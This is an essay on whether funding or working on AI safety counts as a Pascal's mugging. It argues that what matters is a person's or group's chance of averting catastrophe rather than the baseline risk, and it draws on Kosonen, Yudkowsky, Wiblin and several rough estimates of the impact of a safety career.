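
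Kosonen describes two arguments against work on existential risk that rely on ignoring very small probabilities. According to the Low Risks Argument, the baseline risk of catastrophe, p, is so small that people should ignore it. According to the No Difference Argument, a person's chance of averting catastrophe is so small that people should ignore that chance.

The charge and the reply both depend on how small a probability has to be before people may ignore it. In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen lists several suggested thresholds. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000, because that was the probability that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, and reasonable people don't worry about it. Condorcet, a French mathematician of the same century, used similar reasoning to reach 1 in 144,768. The philosopher Bradley Monton suggests 1 in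 2 quadrillion, but thinks that reasonable people may set different thresholds. Buffon's threshold is 200 billion times as high as Monton's.

The Low Risks Argument fails by any of these standards if the usual estimates are even roughly right. Kosonen cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 6 and the risk from AI at 1 in 10, which is a thousand times Buffon's threshold.

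Someone could try to defend the argument by dividing the risk into smaller pieces. A 10% risk spread evenly over a century is about 1 in 9 million for each hour, which is below Condorcet's threshold. A person who ignored every outcome below that threshold would ignore the catastrophe in each hour, and so ignore it for the whole century. Kosonen thinks it would be mad to dismiss a high risk this way, but says that the simplest kind of probability discounting has trouble avoiding it. She describes another kind, tail discounting, which ranks possible outcomes from best to worst and ignores only the improbable ones at either end. If there is a reasonable chance of something worse than extinction, such as a future full of suffering, then extinction is not at the end of the ranking and still counts, however finely the century is divided.

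The No Difference Argument is harder to dismiss. Kosonen explains it by dividing the possibilities into three: catastrophe happens whatever you do, it doesn't happen whatever you do, or it depends on what you do. Suppose the baseline risk is 10% and you have a 1 in a million chance of averting the catastrophe. Then there is a 9.9999% chance that it happens whatever you do, a 90% chance that it doesn't happen whatever you do, and a 0.0001% chance that it depends on what you do. If the baseline risk rises to 50%, the first probability can rise to 49.9999% while the last stays at 0.0001%. Someone who ignores probabilities that small will ignore the chance of averting the catastrophe in both cases.

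Kosonen considers this the strongest argument against longtermism that she examines. She accepts that many people's chance of making a difference may be below some reasonable thresholds. But she rejects the argument, partly because of what many people can achieve together and partly because this kind of discounting has its own faults. Some versions lead a person to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

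If the Low Risks Argument were right, the No Difference Argument would be right too, since the chance of averting a catastrophe can't exceed the baseline risk. But showing that a catastrophe is likely disproves only the Low Risks Argument.

### What the critics claim

In *The Great AI Swindle*, Dylan Evans (2015), a writer and company founder, accuses some very intelligent people of falling for a Pascal's mugging when they worry about superintelligent machines. Most of the essay is a Low Risks Argument. Evans grants that such machines could be dangerous but thinks that other risks this century are more pressing and more probable. When he applies the mugging to AI, however, he refers to a small chance of unfriendly AI "or a small chance of preventing it", treating the two as interchangeable. If the chance of unfriendly AI turned out to be 30%, that would defeat the argument based on the first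 probability but not the one based on the second.

Evans also points out that the people who raise the alarm get donations from it and get to see themselves as saviours of mankind. This is a good reason to check their claims about the danger and about their own usefulness, but it doesn't show that they are wrong about either.

Matthews's wizard example is also ambiguous. If the wizard is a fraud, presumably no extinction is coming, so both the catastrophe and its prevention are improbable. But his main example is a clear No Difference Argument. In a passage that Alexander (2015) quotes in *Stop Adding Zeroes*, Matthews says that a $1,000 donation to MIRI might lower the probability that AI kills everyone by 10^-17, or by a far smaller number, which Alexander counts as 10^-66. With 10^52 lives at stake, the donation would save an expected 10^35 lives if the larger figure is right, and less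 than a trillionth of a life if the smaller one is. Matthews doesn't believe that anyone understands the danger well enough to say which figure is closer to the truth.

Alexander answers that nothing is as improbable as 10^-66. He imagines a researcher who is about to switch on a dangerous AI when a tornado sucks him into the air. A meteorite hits him, terrorists blow up the building he lands on, and a newspaper drifts over his body. The newspaper reports that Trump and Sanders tied exactly in the 2016 election, and its lottery results show that the researcher has won the jackpot for the second week in a row. Alexander multiplies the probabilities of these events and gets 10^-65. Matthews's figure of 10^-66 would make a useful donation ten times less likely than the whole sequence.

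It is a good answer to 10^-66, and unlike most replies to the mugging charge, it concerns the effect of the donation. But it doesn't establish the other figure, 10^-17, which is fifty times smaller than Monton's threshold, the most permissive of the three. Anyone who donated because of a 10^-17 chance would be giving in to a Pascal's mugging. Alexander says that people worried about AI generally agree that such reasoning is shaky and seldom use it. That may well be right, but they then need a better estimate of what a $1,000 donation does, and he doesn't offer one.

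Carey's answer confuses the two probabilities. He says that Matthews gave no argument that the chance of doing useful safety research is below 1 in 100. Matthews had doubted, among other things, whether human-level AI is possible and whether intelligence alone would give a computer power over people. Carey replies that someone who is merely uncertain about these points should guess closer to 50%. But both points are about whether the catastrophe will happen. A 50% chance that AI could overpower humanity doesn't mean a $1,000 donation has a 50% chance of stopping it. The reader who had attended the conference made much the same point, writing that nobody could reasonably give such a donation a 25% chance of success.

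Another reader asked Carey for evidence of "a credible chance of altering the outcome". Carey replied that this was harder to show. By 2015 the field had produced some interesting theory, a popular book, millions of dollars in donations and meetings with British and German officials, but none of this yet showed how to make AI safe. Carey did address efficacy, arguing that a young movement growing this quickly had more than a trivial chance of finding a way.

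Bram Cohen, the programmer who created BitTorrent, tells the story with an alien who needs $20 to repair his spaceship and promises to return with enough wealth to bring about utopia. Cohen argues that if everyone on a planet fell for this, they would spend nearly everything they had on con artists and have nothing left for a real alien in distress. He would therefore tell the stranger that he is willing in principle to give vast sums to stranded aliens but needs to see some evidence first.

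Cohen is responding to people who say that AI will inevitably bring armageddon and that any work on AI only hastens it. They therefore put the risk about as high as it can be. Cohen objects that they are speculating and that the opposite claims are just as plausible. AI might bring utopia, in which case people should hurry, or safety-minded work on AI might delay disaster for decades. He adds that the institutes devoted to AI safety have achieved next to nothing.

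These objections are mainly about efficacy, so showing that the risk is high doesn't answer them. The weak point in Cohen's argument is the word "just" in "just as plausible". Speculation in both directions doesn't show that an action is as likely to cause a catastrophe as to avert one. Cohen himself favours one side, since he approves of researchers who build AI with a strong focus on safety.

Matthews has since changed his mind. In *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), he writes that he was extremely obviously wrong to dismiss AI in 2015. He now works for the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, which funds work on AI safety. At the conference he had met Chris Olah, then at Google, Amanda Askell, then working on a doctorate in philosophy, and Buck Shlegeris, then a software engineer at PayPal. Olah more or less founded mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes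 on inside neural networks, and helped start Anthropic. Askell is responsible for the personality of Claude, Anthropic's AI, and Shlegeris founded the safety research group Redwood Research.

Their careers are some evidence against the No Difference Argument, since they show how much a few people could influence a young field. But Matthews names the ones who succeeded, so their careers don't show what a typical attendee could expect. Influence over AI is also not the same as a lower probability of catastrophe. Matthews mostly confesses to a different mistake, which was not taking seriously the idea that AI would become important and might be dangerous. The progress of AI since 2015 has shown that he was wrong about that, but it doesn't show what anyone's donation achieved.

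### "Ten per cent isn't Pascalian"

Most people who reject the charge point to the size of the risk. Price raises the mugging as an objection to his own principle that unlikely disasters deserve attention. If tiny probabilities count, he asks, won't the principle forbid almost anything, so long as somebody describes a large enough disaster? He calls this reasonable, and thinks any practical answer will have to rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern. But he considers the objection irrelevant to AI, where the claimed probabilities of disaster are "very far from tiny".

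Häggström makes a similar remark in a footnote to *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He is wary of writing that the probability of an AI catastrophe is "nonzero", because readers tend to take this to mean "very small". He says he isn't making a Pascal's wager argument, and that his estimate for the next hundred years is close to Ord's 10%.

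The writer Ozy Brennan gives a fuller version of this reply in *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*. Brennan asked people who work in AI safety how likely humanity was to go extinct in the next decade and heard 10%, 20%, 50% and sometimes 99%. Nobody said 1 in a sextillion (a 1 followed by 21 zeros) and then appealed to the number of future people. Brennan's own guess, if forced to pick a number, is about 1%, roughly the share of people who have red hair or who speak Korean natively. People often think about probabilities of this size without getting confused. The developers of a new malaria vaccine would not say it had a 1% chance of killing everyone, and Brennan thinks a technology whose developers do say this needs heavy regulation.

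Yudkowsky made an earlier form of the argument in *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* in March 2009, after someone asked him whether taking seriously the possibility that humanity has an infinite future was a form of Pascal's wager. He replies that Pascal's reasoning fails because the probability is tiny and because other gods, equally improbable, might punish the same belief that the Christian God rewards, not because the payoff is large. He argues that when people hear of an enormous payoff, they are reminded of the wager and assume that the probability must be tiny, since the argument would work even if it were. They then conclude that there is no need to think about it.

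Yudkowsky's main example is cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope that future doctors can revive them. When someone says that it could give a person a thousand more years of life, someone else replies "Pascal's wager". Yudkowsky thinks this comparison is mistaken because he believes cryonics has a substantial chance of working.

The probability that cryonics works is almost the same as the probability that signing up for it makes a difference, because a person whose body isn't frozen has no chance of revival. When later writers applied the same argument to AI, they replaced the probability that the action works with the probability that the disaster happens. They still said "the probability isn't tiny", but they were no longer referring to the chance that a person's effort would make a difference.

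It is a convincing reply to the Low Risks Argument. A critic who thinks 10% is far too high would still have to lower it by a factor of a thousand just to reach Buffon's threshold. Bostrom explains why it is difficult to go lower than that. The chance that an argument for an extremely low risk contains a mistake can be much larger than the estimated risk. Suppose a careful analysis puts the risk at 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 100 chance that the analysis is badly wrong, in which case the risk is 1%. The overall risk is then about 1 in 10,000, and nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake.

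The same reply does not answer the No Difference Argument, as Brennan's essay illustrates. Brennan criticises people who believe that a 1 in a sextillion chance of improving the long-term future outweighs everything else, and then people who use that bad argument to dismiss all work on existential risk. Both groups are discussing a person's chance of influencing the future. Brennan answers the second group by saying that extinction has a 10% or a 1% probability, but this does not establish how likely a person is to influence the future.

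Brennan's objections to acting on tiny probabilities would also apply when the risk is large but a person can hardly affect it. If an intervention has a 1 in a sextillion chance of working, its accidental effects become as important as the intended one. For example, your career might matter most because you once delayed a stranger on the way home, so the stranger conceived a different child, who grew up to be a genius. People who compare many speculative plans also tend to choose the one whose value they have overestimated the most. Raising the baseline risk from 1% to 50% would not fix either problem.

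A reader who works in AI safety commented under the essay that even if the risk isn't vanishingly small, a typical person's influence on it may be. Effective altruists had argued about this on their forums since at least 2022, when some were telling newcomers that a 1% chance of catastrophe is not a Pascal's mugging. Others answered that someone choosing a career should consider the chance that their work makes a difference, which is vastly lower.

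### The stranger and God's coin

A thought experiment posted on those forums in April 2026 makes the objection precise. In it, everybody knows that at the end of time God will toss a coin and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads or to hell if it lands tails.

A stranger in a dark alley now tells you that he can make the coin land heads, and will do so in return for your wallet. You think the chance that he is telling the truth is 1 in a bajillion, where a bajillion is some enormous number. He points out that the fate of ten bajillion people depends on the coin. You object that this sounds like a Pascal's mugging. He replies that it can't be one, because the probability of hell is 50%, which isn't low.

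The stranger is right about the 50%, but hardly anyone would pay him. Handing over the wallet makes a difference only if he is honest and the coin would otherwise have landed tails, and the chance of both is half of 1 in a bajillion. With ten bajillion people at stake, paying still saves an expected five from hell, which is why it can be tempting. If God used a coin that always landed tails, the baseline risk would rise to 100%, but your chance of making a difference would only double, to 1 in a bajillion, because it can't exceed the chance that the stranger is honest.

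Suppose the numbers were reversed, so that hell had a probability of only 1 in 1,000 and you had found a lever that was certain to prevent it. Pulling the lever would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving everyone, and nobody would feel cheated after pulling it.

The two cases suggest that whether an argument is a Pascal's mugging depends on the chance of averting the disaster, not the chance that the disaster happens. Critics who call AI safety a mugging therefore have to show that the work is very unlikely to help, and defenders have to show that it has a reasonable chance of helping. Neither side can do this by quoting p(doom), unless p(doom) is so small that the work is also very unlikely to avert a catastrophe.

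People may refuse the stranger because he behaves like a thief, rather than because the chance he offers is so small. If an asteroid had a 50% chance of hitting the Earth, and engineers had tested the only available rocket and found a 1 in 10 million chance that it would deflect the asteroid, many people would want to launch it, although Buffon and Condorcet would both ignore so small a chance. The engineers have test results, while the stranger has no evidence and an obvious motive to lie. Cohen's demand for evidence may therefore explain our reluctance better than the size of the number does, and the story in the alley doesn't prove that every very small chance is a mugging. But it does prove that a high baseline risk is no reason to pay. The stranger's offer is as bad when the risk is 50% as it would be if he had threatened you with a hell that nobody else had heard of, and for the same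 reason.

### The missing premise

People who use the standard reply have the good defence that they are usually answering a different critic, one who accepts that strong action by society could greatly reduce the danger but suspects that the case for it depends entirely on the enormous stakes. The only open question for that critic is whether the danger is real, and a high probability of catastrophe settles it. On this account, hardly anyone claims that an AI catastrophe is likely but so much harder to prevent than other disasters that trying to prevent it would be a mugging. The argument is also usually about what a government or the world should do, not about one person's career.

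The reply then contains an unstated premise. Written out for a government, the argument goes like this:

1. The probability of an AI catastrophe is high.
2. If that probability is high, the government has a good chance of averting the catastrophe.
3. So the government has a good chance of averting it, and trying to do so is not a Pascal's mugging.

The conclusion doesn't follow without the second line, but most people in this debate find that line easy to accept. It seems safe to leave unsaid because governments can pass laws, inspect companies and negotiate treaties. Still, it may not be true even of governments, and people who think it is too late to control AI would deny it.

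Applied to one person, the second line means that if catastrophe is likely, that person has a good chance of averting it. Nobody would leave this assumption unstated when discussing other dangers. A large war may be likely, and a retired dentist in Ohio may still be unable to prevent it. The stranger in the alley relied on the same assumption when he went from the 50% chance of hell to the value of his offer.

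Whether the standard reply works therefore depends on its audience. Price was writing about how a scientific journal should discuss AI, and Brennan was arguing for regulation. Neither was asking readers to donate or change jobs, so both can fairly assume that a society that took the danger seriously could do something about it. Matthews, however, asked what a $1,000 donation would do. Among donors like that, doubt about whether a donation would help is more common than the defence implies. Some effective altruists say that everyone they know who dislikes giving to AI safety has this doubt. Many people who hear the reply are also wondering whether they were wrong to choose a career on the basis of a calculation, and they can't settle that from the probability of catastrophe.

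*Pascal's Wager Is Defined by Low Probabilities Not by Large Payoffs*, a comment from an older online discussion, avoids the problem by applying the test to humanity instead of the individual. By its standard, a tiny effect per dollar is normal in any large effort that either succeeds or fails, and the effort is a Pascal's wager only if the whole route to a good outcome for humanity is improbable. This is a better test than p(doom) because it concerns the probability of success. But it assumes that a donor may count humanity's chance of success instead of the chance that her own donation makes the difference.

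### Is one person's chance high enough?

The argument accompanying the thought experiment is that both sides are mistaken and AI safety is not a mugging, because your own chance of averting catastrophe is high, or at least high enough. The outcome is still undecided, and you are at most about four degrees of separation from the presidents and company heads who will influence it most. You can influence them through a few other people, so your chances are far better than 1 in a bajillion.

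That last claim is surely true, but almost any chance is better than 1 in a bajillion. The important figure is the chance left at the end of the chain. Suppose that at each of four steps you have a 1 in 10 chance of getting the next person to act on your view. The chance that a president or chief executive acts on it is then 1 in 10,000. If that decision has a 1 in 100 chance of preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise happen, your chance of averting it is 1 in a million. If each of the four steps has a 1 in 100 chance instead, your chance is 1 in 10 billion. Four degrees of separation are compatible with either figure, and they also connect these leaders to everyone who wants the opposite decision.

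Some people can shorten the chain from four steps to one by speaking directly to a legislator. Legislators and their staff are often willing to meet constituents. With the same 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, the chance becomes 1 in 1,000, but only if the legislator's decision matters as much as a president's, which it seldom does. Defenders of AI safety careers have suggested figures between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 million for what one person can contribute. The top of that range is 100,000 times the bottom, a far larger gap than the 99-fold one between people who put the risk of catastrophe at 1% and people who put it at 99%.

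Whether 1 in a million is high enough depends on the threshold. It is below Buffon's and Condorcet's, but two billion times Monton's. Wiblin, whom Carey quotes, compares such work with volunteering in an American presidential campaign. He estimates a volunteer's chance of swinging the result at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million, and says he has never heard anyone dismiss campaigning because it combines a low probability with a high payoff.

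Yudkowsky sets a stricter standard in *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*, where he writes that anyone who plans a life around a 1 in 10,000 chance of a huge payoff is almost certain to fail in practice, unless the chance is really larger than it looks. A career change may take decades, while Wiblin's campaign volunteer gives up some evenings, so it is reasonable to require a higher chance of success for the career change. By Yudkowsky's standard, a 1 in a million chance of averting catastrophe is too small by a factor of at least a hundred, even if catastrophe is otherwise certain.

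## Whose chance counts: one person's, a project's or everyone's together

In 2013, just after Yudkowsky published an essay rejecting any multiplication of tiny probabilities by huge payoffs, a reader asked him whether they had a bad reason for giving $100 to his nonprofit, MIRI. The reader thought MIRI had a fair chance of reducing existential risk. The $100 would raise that chance by only a tiny amount, but so much was at stake that the increase seemed worth the money.

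He replied that this would be a Pascal's wager only if humanity's overall chance of a good outcome were tiny. Even if work on safe AI has a serious chance of saving the world, each extra dollar can account for only a tiny share of the result, and he thought it sensible to compare those shares when two projects are competing for the same money.

If 100,000 people join a large project one after another and together raise its chance of success from zero to 100%, each adds 1 in 100,000 on average. Buffon thought that people could ignore a probability of 1 in 10,000. If everyone applied his threshold to their own contribution, no one would join, and the project would fail even though it would have succeeded with all of them.

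Yudkowsky needs this argument more than most people because he is reluctant to act on small chances in his own life. In the same discussion he said he was usually willing to ignore a one-off 0.1% chance and would be uncomfortable building his life around a 10% chance. Hardly any researcher or donor has even a 0.1% chance of personally averting an AI catastrophe, so by these standards only the whole effort's chance of success can justify the work.

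But a good chance for the whole effort doesn't mean that one more contribution helps. If engineers have a rocket with a 90% chance of deflecting an asteroid, and already have all the money they can use, the rocket easily passes Yudkowsky's test, but donating another $100 wouldn't improve its chance.

### Asteroids and wallets

*Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) gives the clearest case for counting everyone's chances together. In its example, an asteroid will almost certainly hit the Earth unless somebody stops it. Many defence systems can fire at it, but each shot has only a tiny chance of hitting and leaves its operator slightly worse off. If enough systems fire, at least one will almost certainly hit the asteroid.

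If 100,000 systems each have an independent 1 in 20,000 chance of hitting the asteroid and all of them fire, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.3%. An operator who uses Buffon's threshold ignores the 1 in 20,000 chance, considers only the downside of firing and does nothing. If every operator reasons the same way, nobody fires and the asteroid hits the Earth. Kosonen calls this an Each-We Dilemma, the philosopher Derek Parfit's term for cases in which each person does better by a theory's standards but all of them together do worse by the same standards. The dilemma does not come from selfishness, since every operator wants to save the Earth.

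One operator's chance of making the difference falls as the others become more likely to succeed. If she alone fires, her chance is 1 in 20,000. If the others fire too, her shot matters only if it hits and the other 99,999 miss, which has a probability of about 1 in 3 million.

Someone who maximises expected value would take the shot, because with 8 billion lives at stake, a 1 in 3 million chance of saving them is worth about 2,700 lives, far more than a shot costs. Whose chance counts therefore matters mainly to people who think everyone should ignore very small chances.

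Kosonen argues that these people have to ask whether the group has a reasonable chance of making a difference, a requirement she calls Collective Difference-Making. Some defenders of probability discounting already say something similar about one person's choices over time. By one rough calculation for Britain, a pedestrian who crosses a road without looking has about an 8 in a million chance of being injured. Someone who did this daily for 50 years would have about a 14% chance of being injured, so it would be foolish to ignore the danger because each crossing adds so little to it.

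A reader of the story about the stranger in the alley made the same point with wallets. Suppose there are a bajillion separate actions, each about as costly as losing a wallet, and each makes heaven slightly more likely. For example, the stranger might collect wallets from a bajillion people. Together, the actions guarantee heaven for ten bajillion people. Someone who refused every action because its effect was negligible would send all those people to hell to avoid a much smaller total cost.

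Both stories work because the small chances add up, which they don't in the original mugging. Kosonen points out in a footnote that even if a vast number of people each paid the mugger, it would still be very unlikely that any of them got the reward, because either he has magical powers or he doesn't. Payments after the first therefore barely raise the chance that anyone gets it.

If 10,000 AI safety researchers each have an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a solution, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. If they are all developing a single idea that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, the group's chance is also 1 in 10,000, however many people join. Actual AI safety research is presumably somewhere in between. Research groups try different methods, but many of them rely on the same assumptions, for instance that companies will have time to use the results and will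 want to. Anyone counting the whole effort therefore has to estimate its chance of success directly, because multiplying one person's chance by the number of people doesn't give the right answer.

Kosonen takes such an estimate from Greaves and MacAskill's *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). They assume at least a 0.1% risk of an AI catastrophe over the coming century, which they consider highly conservative, and judge that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent at least 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. The risk reduction is then 0.1% × 1%, or 1 in 100,000. Kosonen regards this as large enough to count. It is above Condorcet's threshold of 1 in 144,768 but only a tenth of Buffon's.

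If the baseline risk were 5%, the median answer in a survey of AI researchers that both works cite, and the efficacy stayed at 1%, the same $1 billion would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of averting catastrophe and would pass both thresholds. The 1% is a judgement, and Greaves and MacAskill admit that there is no hard quantitative evidence for estimates of this kind. It was also made when the only major foundation concentrating on the problem spent less than $30 million a year on it. At that rate, $1 billion would have paid for more than three decades of the foundation's grants, and money spent later may well achieve less.

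If the baseline risk of catastrophe is 0.1%, a donor who gives $10,000 and is credited with a proportional share of the effect has a 1 in 10 billion chance of averting catastrophe. If the risk is 5%, the chance is 1 in 200 million. Both chances are far below Condorcet's threshold. Kosonen would still count the donation, because all the donors together have a reasonable chance of averting catastrophe.

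### A team of five

In 2015 Wiblin worked through a smaller example to show that AI safety need not involve tiny probabilities. Someone might believe there is a 10% chance of humanity creating a superintelligence within 100 years, and a 30% chance of solving the safety problem if people work on it harder and earlier. Five suitable researchers working on it from now until the end of their careers might raise the chance of a solution by a hundredth of that, or 0.3 percentage points. Together they would have a 10% × 0.3% = 0.03% chance of making the difference, or 0.006% each if it is divided equally.

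Buffon's threshold falls between these two figures. Spreading one person's share over a 40-year career gives a number too small for Condorcet as well.

| Whose chance | Probability | Buffon (1 in 10,000) | Condorcet (1 in 144,768) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team of five | 1 in 3,333 | Count it | Count it |
| One member | 1 in 16,667 | Ignore it | Count it |
| One year of one member's work | 1 in 667,000 | Ignore it | Ignore it |

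By Buffon's standard, then, each member should ignore the project, but the team as a whole should not. Wiblin had noticed this kind of result in an earlier essay, *If elections aren’t a Pascal’s mugging, existential risk shouldn’t be either*. He found it weird that an adviser using a threshold could warn one person off a project but recommend it to a group of 100, and he concluded that a good answer to Pascal's mugging couldn't depend on a threshold.

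Buffon's threshold is a baseline risk, a man's chance of dying within a day. Condorcet's is a difference between two risks, like Δ, so it better matches what a researcher or donor is trying to judge. He subtracted a 37-year-old man's chance of dying within a day from a 47-year-old's, because nobody worries about the difference. Both thresholds concern one person's death, however, and someone who ignores a 1 in 10,000 chance of his own death needn't ignore the same chance of everyone's.

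Some of the oddity disappears once it is clear who is choosing what. A foundation deciding whether the team will exist controls the full 0.03%. An applicant for one of the five jobs controls much less, and nothing if an equally good candidate would otherwise take the post. They have different options, so it is reasonable to give them different advice. But if the project would collapse without all five members, each member's decision is worth the full 0.03%. Dividing by five therefore doesn't always give the difference one person makes, even though it shares the credit fairly.

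Wiblin offered his numbers only as an illustration and said it was reasonable to think them far too optimistic. They are also out of date. His 10% chance of superintelligence within a century is much too low, so this paragraph uses 90% instead. He also assumed that five people would increase the total effort by a fifth, which implies a field of 25. Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, uses a count of about 1,100 people in 2025. If the effect of five newcomers shrinks in proportion, the field's growth outweighs the higher probability of superintelligence, and their combined chance falls to about 0.006%, the same as one member's chance in the original example.

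### The objection that nobody chooses for everyone

One reader of a summary of Kosonen's argument objected that the group's chance of success is irrelevant to a consequentialist's decision. Consequentialists judge an act by its results, so they compare the results of the options they have. The operator of an asteroid defence system can choose only whether she herself fires, so the 99.3% chance of success if everyone fires gives her no reason to do anything.

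This seems right but incomplete. What the others do still matters to her, but as something to predict. If she expects nobody else to fire, her shot has a 1 in 20,000 chance of saving the Earth, and if she expects everyone to, it has a 1 in 3 million chance. Strangely, under Collective Difference-Making she should fire when thousands of other operators face the same choice but not when she is alone, so she fires only when her shot is less likely to matter.

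Kosonen acknowledges this dependence on other people as a drawback of her view. A person's duties could change because of asteroids approaching planets in a distant galaxy. It is also unclear who belongs to the group, including whether small children do, and how anyone could know how many others face similarly small probabilities. If the group is large enough, the view allows people to ignore hardly any small probabilities.

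One reply to the objection comes from rule utilitarianism, the theory that people should follow the rules that would have the best results if everyone accepted them. A rule of firing at asteroids would save the Earth, so each operator should fire. The objector answers that nobody can choose the rules others follow, and that following a rule designed for perfect cooperation may do harm when others don't cooperate. The dispute about whether one AI company should stop development while its rivals continue is also about whether to follow a rule that others are not following.

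Evidential decision theorists recommend the act with the best expected results given that you choose it, whether or not it causes them. Most people assume instead that a choice should depend on what it causes. On the evidential view, if other operators think as you do, your decision to fire is evidence that they will fire too, so you can take some account of their shots.

How much this helps depends on how similarly people decide. Suppose you are one of 1,000 people who each have a 1 in a million chance of averting a catastrophe, and the chances add up. If the others are all sure to decide as you do, the chance of success is 1 in 1,000 if you say yes and zero if you say no. If the expected number of others who say yes is only two higher when you do, the chance of success is only 3 in a million higher. Kosonen notes that when the evidence is weak, the theory gives no more reason to fire than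 ordinary reasoning does. The objector finds the theory plausible but doubts that it makes enough difference, unless the universe is large enough to contain a great many people who reason almost identically, which the objector thinks is fairly likely.

Kosonen also discusses the philosopher Julia Nefsky, who argues that a person can help to bring something about without making the difference. A vote for the better candidate helps her win even if she wins by thousands, as long as nobody knew beforehand whether she would get enough votes. Many people see voting this way, and Kosonen suggests that someone who works to prevent a catastrophe could have the same kind of reason to act. But Nefsky seems to exclude cases like the asteroid, in which each person has a small chance of success regardless of what the others do. Her view also doesn't specify how strong the reason is, so it can't help a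 donor choose between AI safety and malaria nets.

Kosonen doesn't try to settle which of these justifications is best, because she thinks her conclusion follows either way. If people should count the group's chance, then small individual chances don't defeat the case for reducing existential risk. If they shouldn't, then ignoring small chances leads to disasters like the asteroid, so people should stop ignoring them. But someone who stops ignoring small chances loses the simplest reason for refusing the stranger in the alley and needs another, such as the lack of any evidence that he is telling the truth.

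For a person deciding what to do with money or a career, the objector has the stronger argument. The relevant number is the difference between that person's options, given a realistic guess about what everyone else will do. The group's chance is still useful for checking whether the effort makes sense at all, which was Yudkowsky's point about MIRI.

### What one more person adds

Measuring that difference is very hard. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* calls randomised trials impossible and Shapley values, which divide credit among people whose contributions depend on one another, "even more impossible". It describes a direct estimate of the risk reduction as feasible "with effort", but favours estimating intermediate results, which an organisation can observe, and checking conclusions for plausibility.

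Several people have made rough direct estimates anyway. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* contains three models from 2023, and *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, from April 2026, contains a middle and a low case. All five start with an assumption about how much the whole field achieves, then divide that amount into shares.

| Estimate | Assumed effect of the whole field | Chance per person |
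|---|---|---|
| *Microdooms*, diminishing returns | An ideal workforce of 100,000 removes 20 percentage points of risk | 1 in 20,000 |
| *Microdooms*, unequal talent | 350 people remove 10 points, and a tenth of them do 90% of the good | 1 in 32,000 for the median person |
| *Microdooms*, steady growth | Growing from 350 people to 10,000 removes 10 points | 1 in 100,000 |
| *Expected utility gain*, middle case | 2,500 people have a 50% chance of a 5% reduction | 1 in 100,000 |
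| *Expected utility gain*, low case | 10,000 people have a 1% chance of a 1% reduction | 1 in 100 million |

All of these chances are below Buffon's threshold, and all but the last are above Condorcet's. But people differ a great deal. In the model with unequal talent, someone at the 90th percentile has a chance of about 1 in 3,700, which is above Buffon's threshold.

The figures depend on the assumptions in the middle column. If 350 people reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points instead of 10, the median person's chance falls from 1 in 32,000 to 1 in 3.2 million. The 2026 estimate is also unclear about what its 5% reduction is a percentage of. Its arithmetic treats extinction as otherwise certain. If the 5% is instead a share of a 10% baseline risk, each researcher's chance in the middle case is 1 in a million.

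Another weakness of dividing by headcount is that it gives the average effect of the people in a field, while someone deciding whether to join needs to know the effect of one more person. A commenter on *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* pointed this out, and thought that 500 researchers would have much more than half the chance of success that 1,000 would. If 500 people have an 8% chance of averting disaster and 1,000 people have a 10% chance, the average for the larger group is 1 in 10,000 per person, but the second 500 add an average of only 1 in 25,000 each.

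Hazem, a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, tried to include more of these complications in a model. It accounts for the low output of new graduates and the few years that may remain before AI takes over the research, and it applies a 70% discount because somebody else might have done the job. In this model, the career is worth as much as donating $13.6 million to charities that save a life for $4,000, which would save 3,400 lives. With 90 billion lives at stake, this implies a chance of about 1 in 26 million that the career averts the catastrophe.

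A member of the forecasting group Samotsvety then pointed out that Hazem had attributed to the group a 0.75% probability of AI catastrophe, when its published figure was 25%. The mistake was easy to find because the forecasters had published their baseline risk. Using the correct figure raises the graduate's chance to roughly 1 in 800,000. Hazem now endorses the post only as an example of what sceptical assumptions imply. Hazem also assumes in the model that each doubling of research effort removes 5% of the risk. That figure is based on a suggestion in a forum comment, and Hazem acknowledges that nobody has measured it.

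Commenters on the same post raised a more serious problem, which is that safety work can do harm. Yudkowsky wrote that the hard part of working on AI is making sure the effect is positive. He thinks that even worthless research does harm by taking attention from better work, and that researchers who exaggerate their results feed false hope. Michael Dickens believes that much past safety research made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development. He would advise people not to start a safety career until they can explain why earlier work did harm and how they will avoid doing the same.

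These objections apply to Δ directly, since it counts harm as well as good. A researcher with a 10 in a million chance of averting a catastrophe and an 8 in a million chance of causing one reduces the risk by only 2 in a million. If instead each of a thousand researchers raises the risk by 1 in a million, together they raise it by 1 in 1,000, and the whole-effort view gives a stronger reason to stop than one researcher's effect does.

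### Votes, helmets and seat belts

Defenders of AI safety work often compare it with voting, which few people consider a Pascal's mugging. By one rule of thumb, a single vote has between a 1/N and a 10/N chance of deciding an election with N voters. With 150 million voters, that is between 1 in 150 million and 1 in 15 million. If the better candidate would make 330 million people better off by an average of $100 each, the vote has an expected value of between $220 and $2,200, a good return on an hour's effort. Buffon and Condorcet would ignore a chance this small, so someone who accepts their thresholds needs another reason to vote.

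The comparison shows that a small chance can be worth taking, but a voter has advantages that a safety researcher lacks. She knows that the votes will settle the election, whereas no amount of research is certain to make AI safe. Her vote can't accidentally count for the other candidate. She can work out her chance from past results and polls, and if she is wrong she has lost an hour. One effective altruist, who puts a safety worker's chance at about 50 in a million, calls it Pascalian to devote a career to that chance but doesn't say the same of voting, because a vote requires little commitment. Many people also vote out of duty or loyalty without thinking about the odds, so their behaviour isn't good evidence that they knowingly accept long odds.

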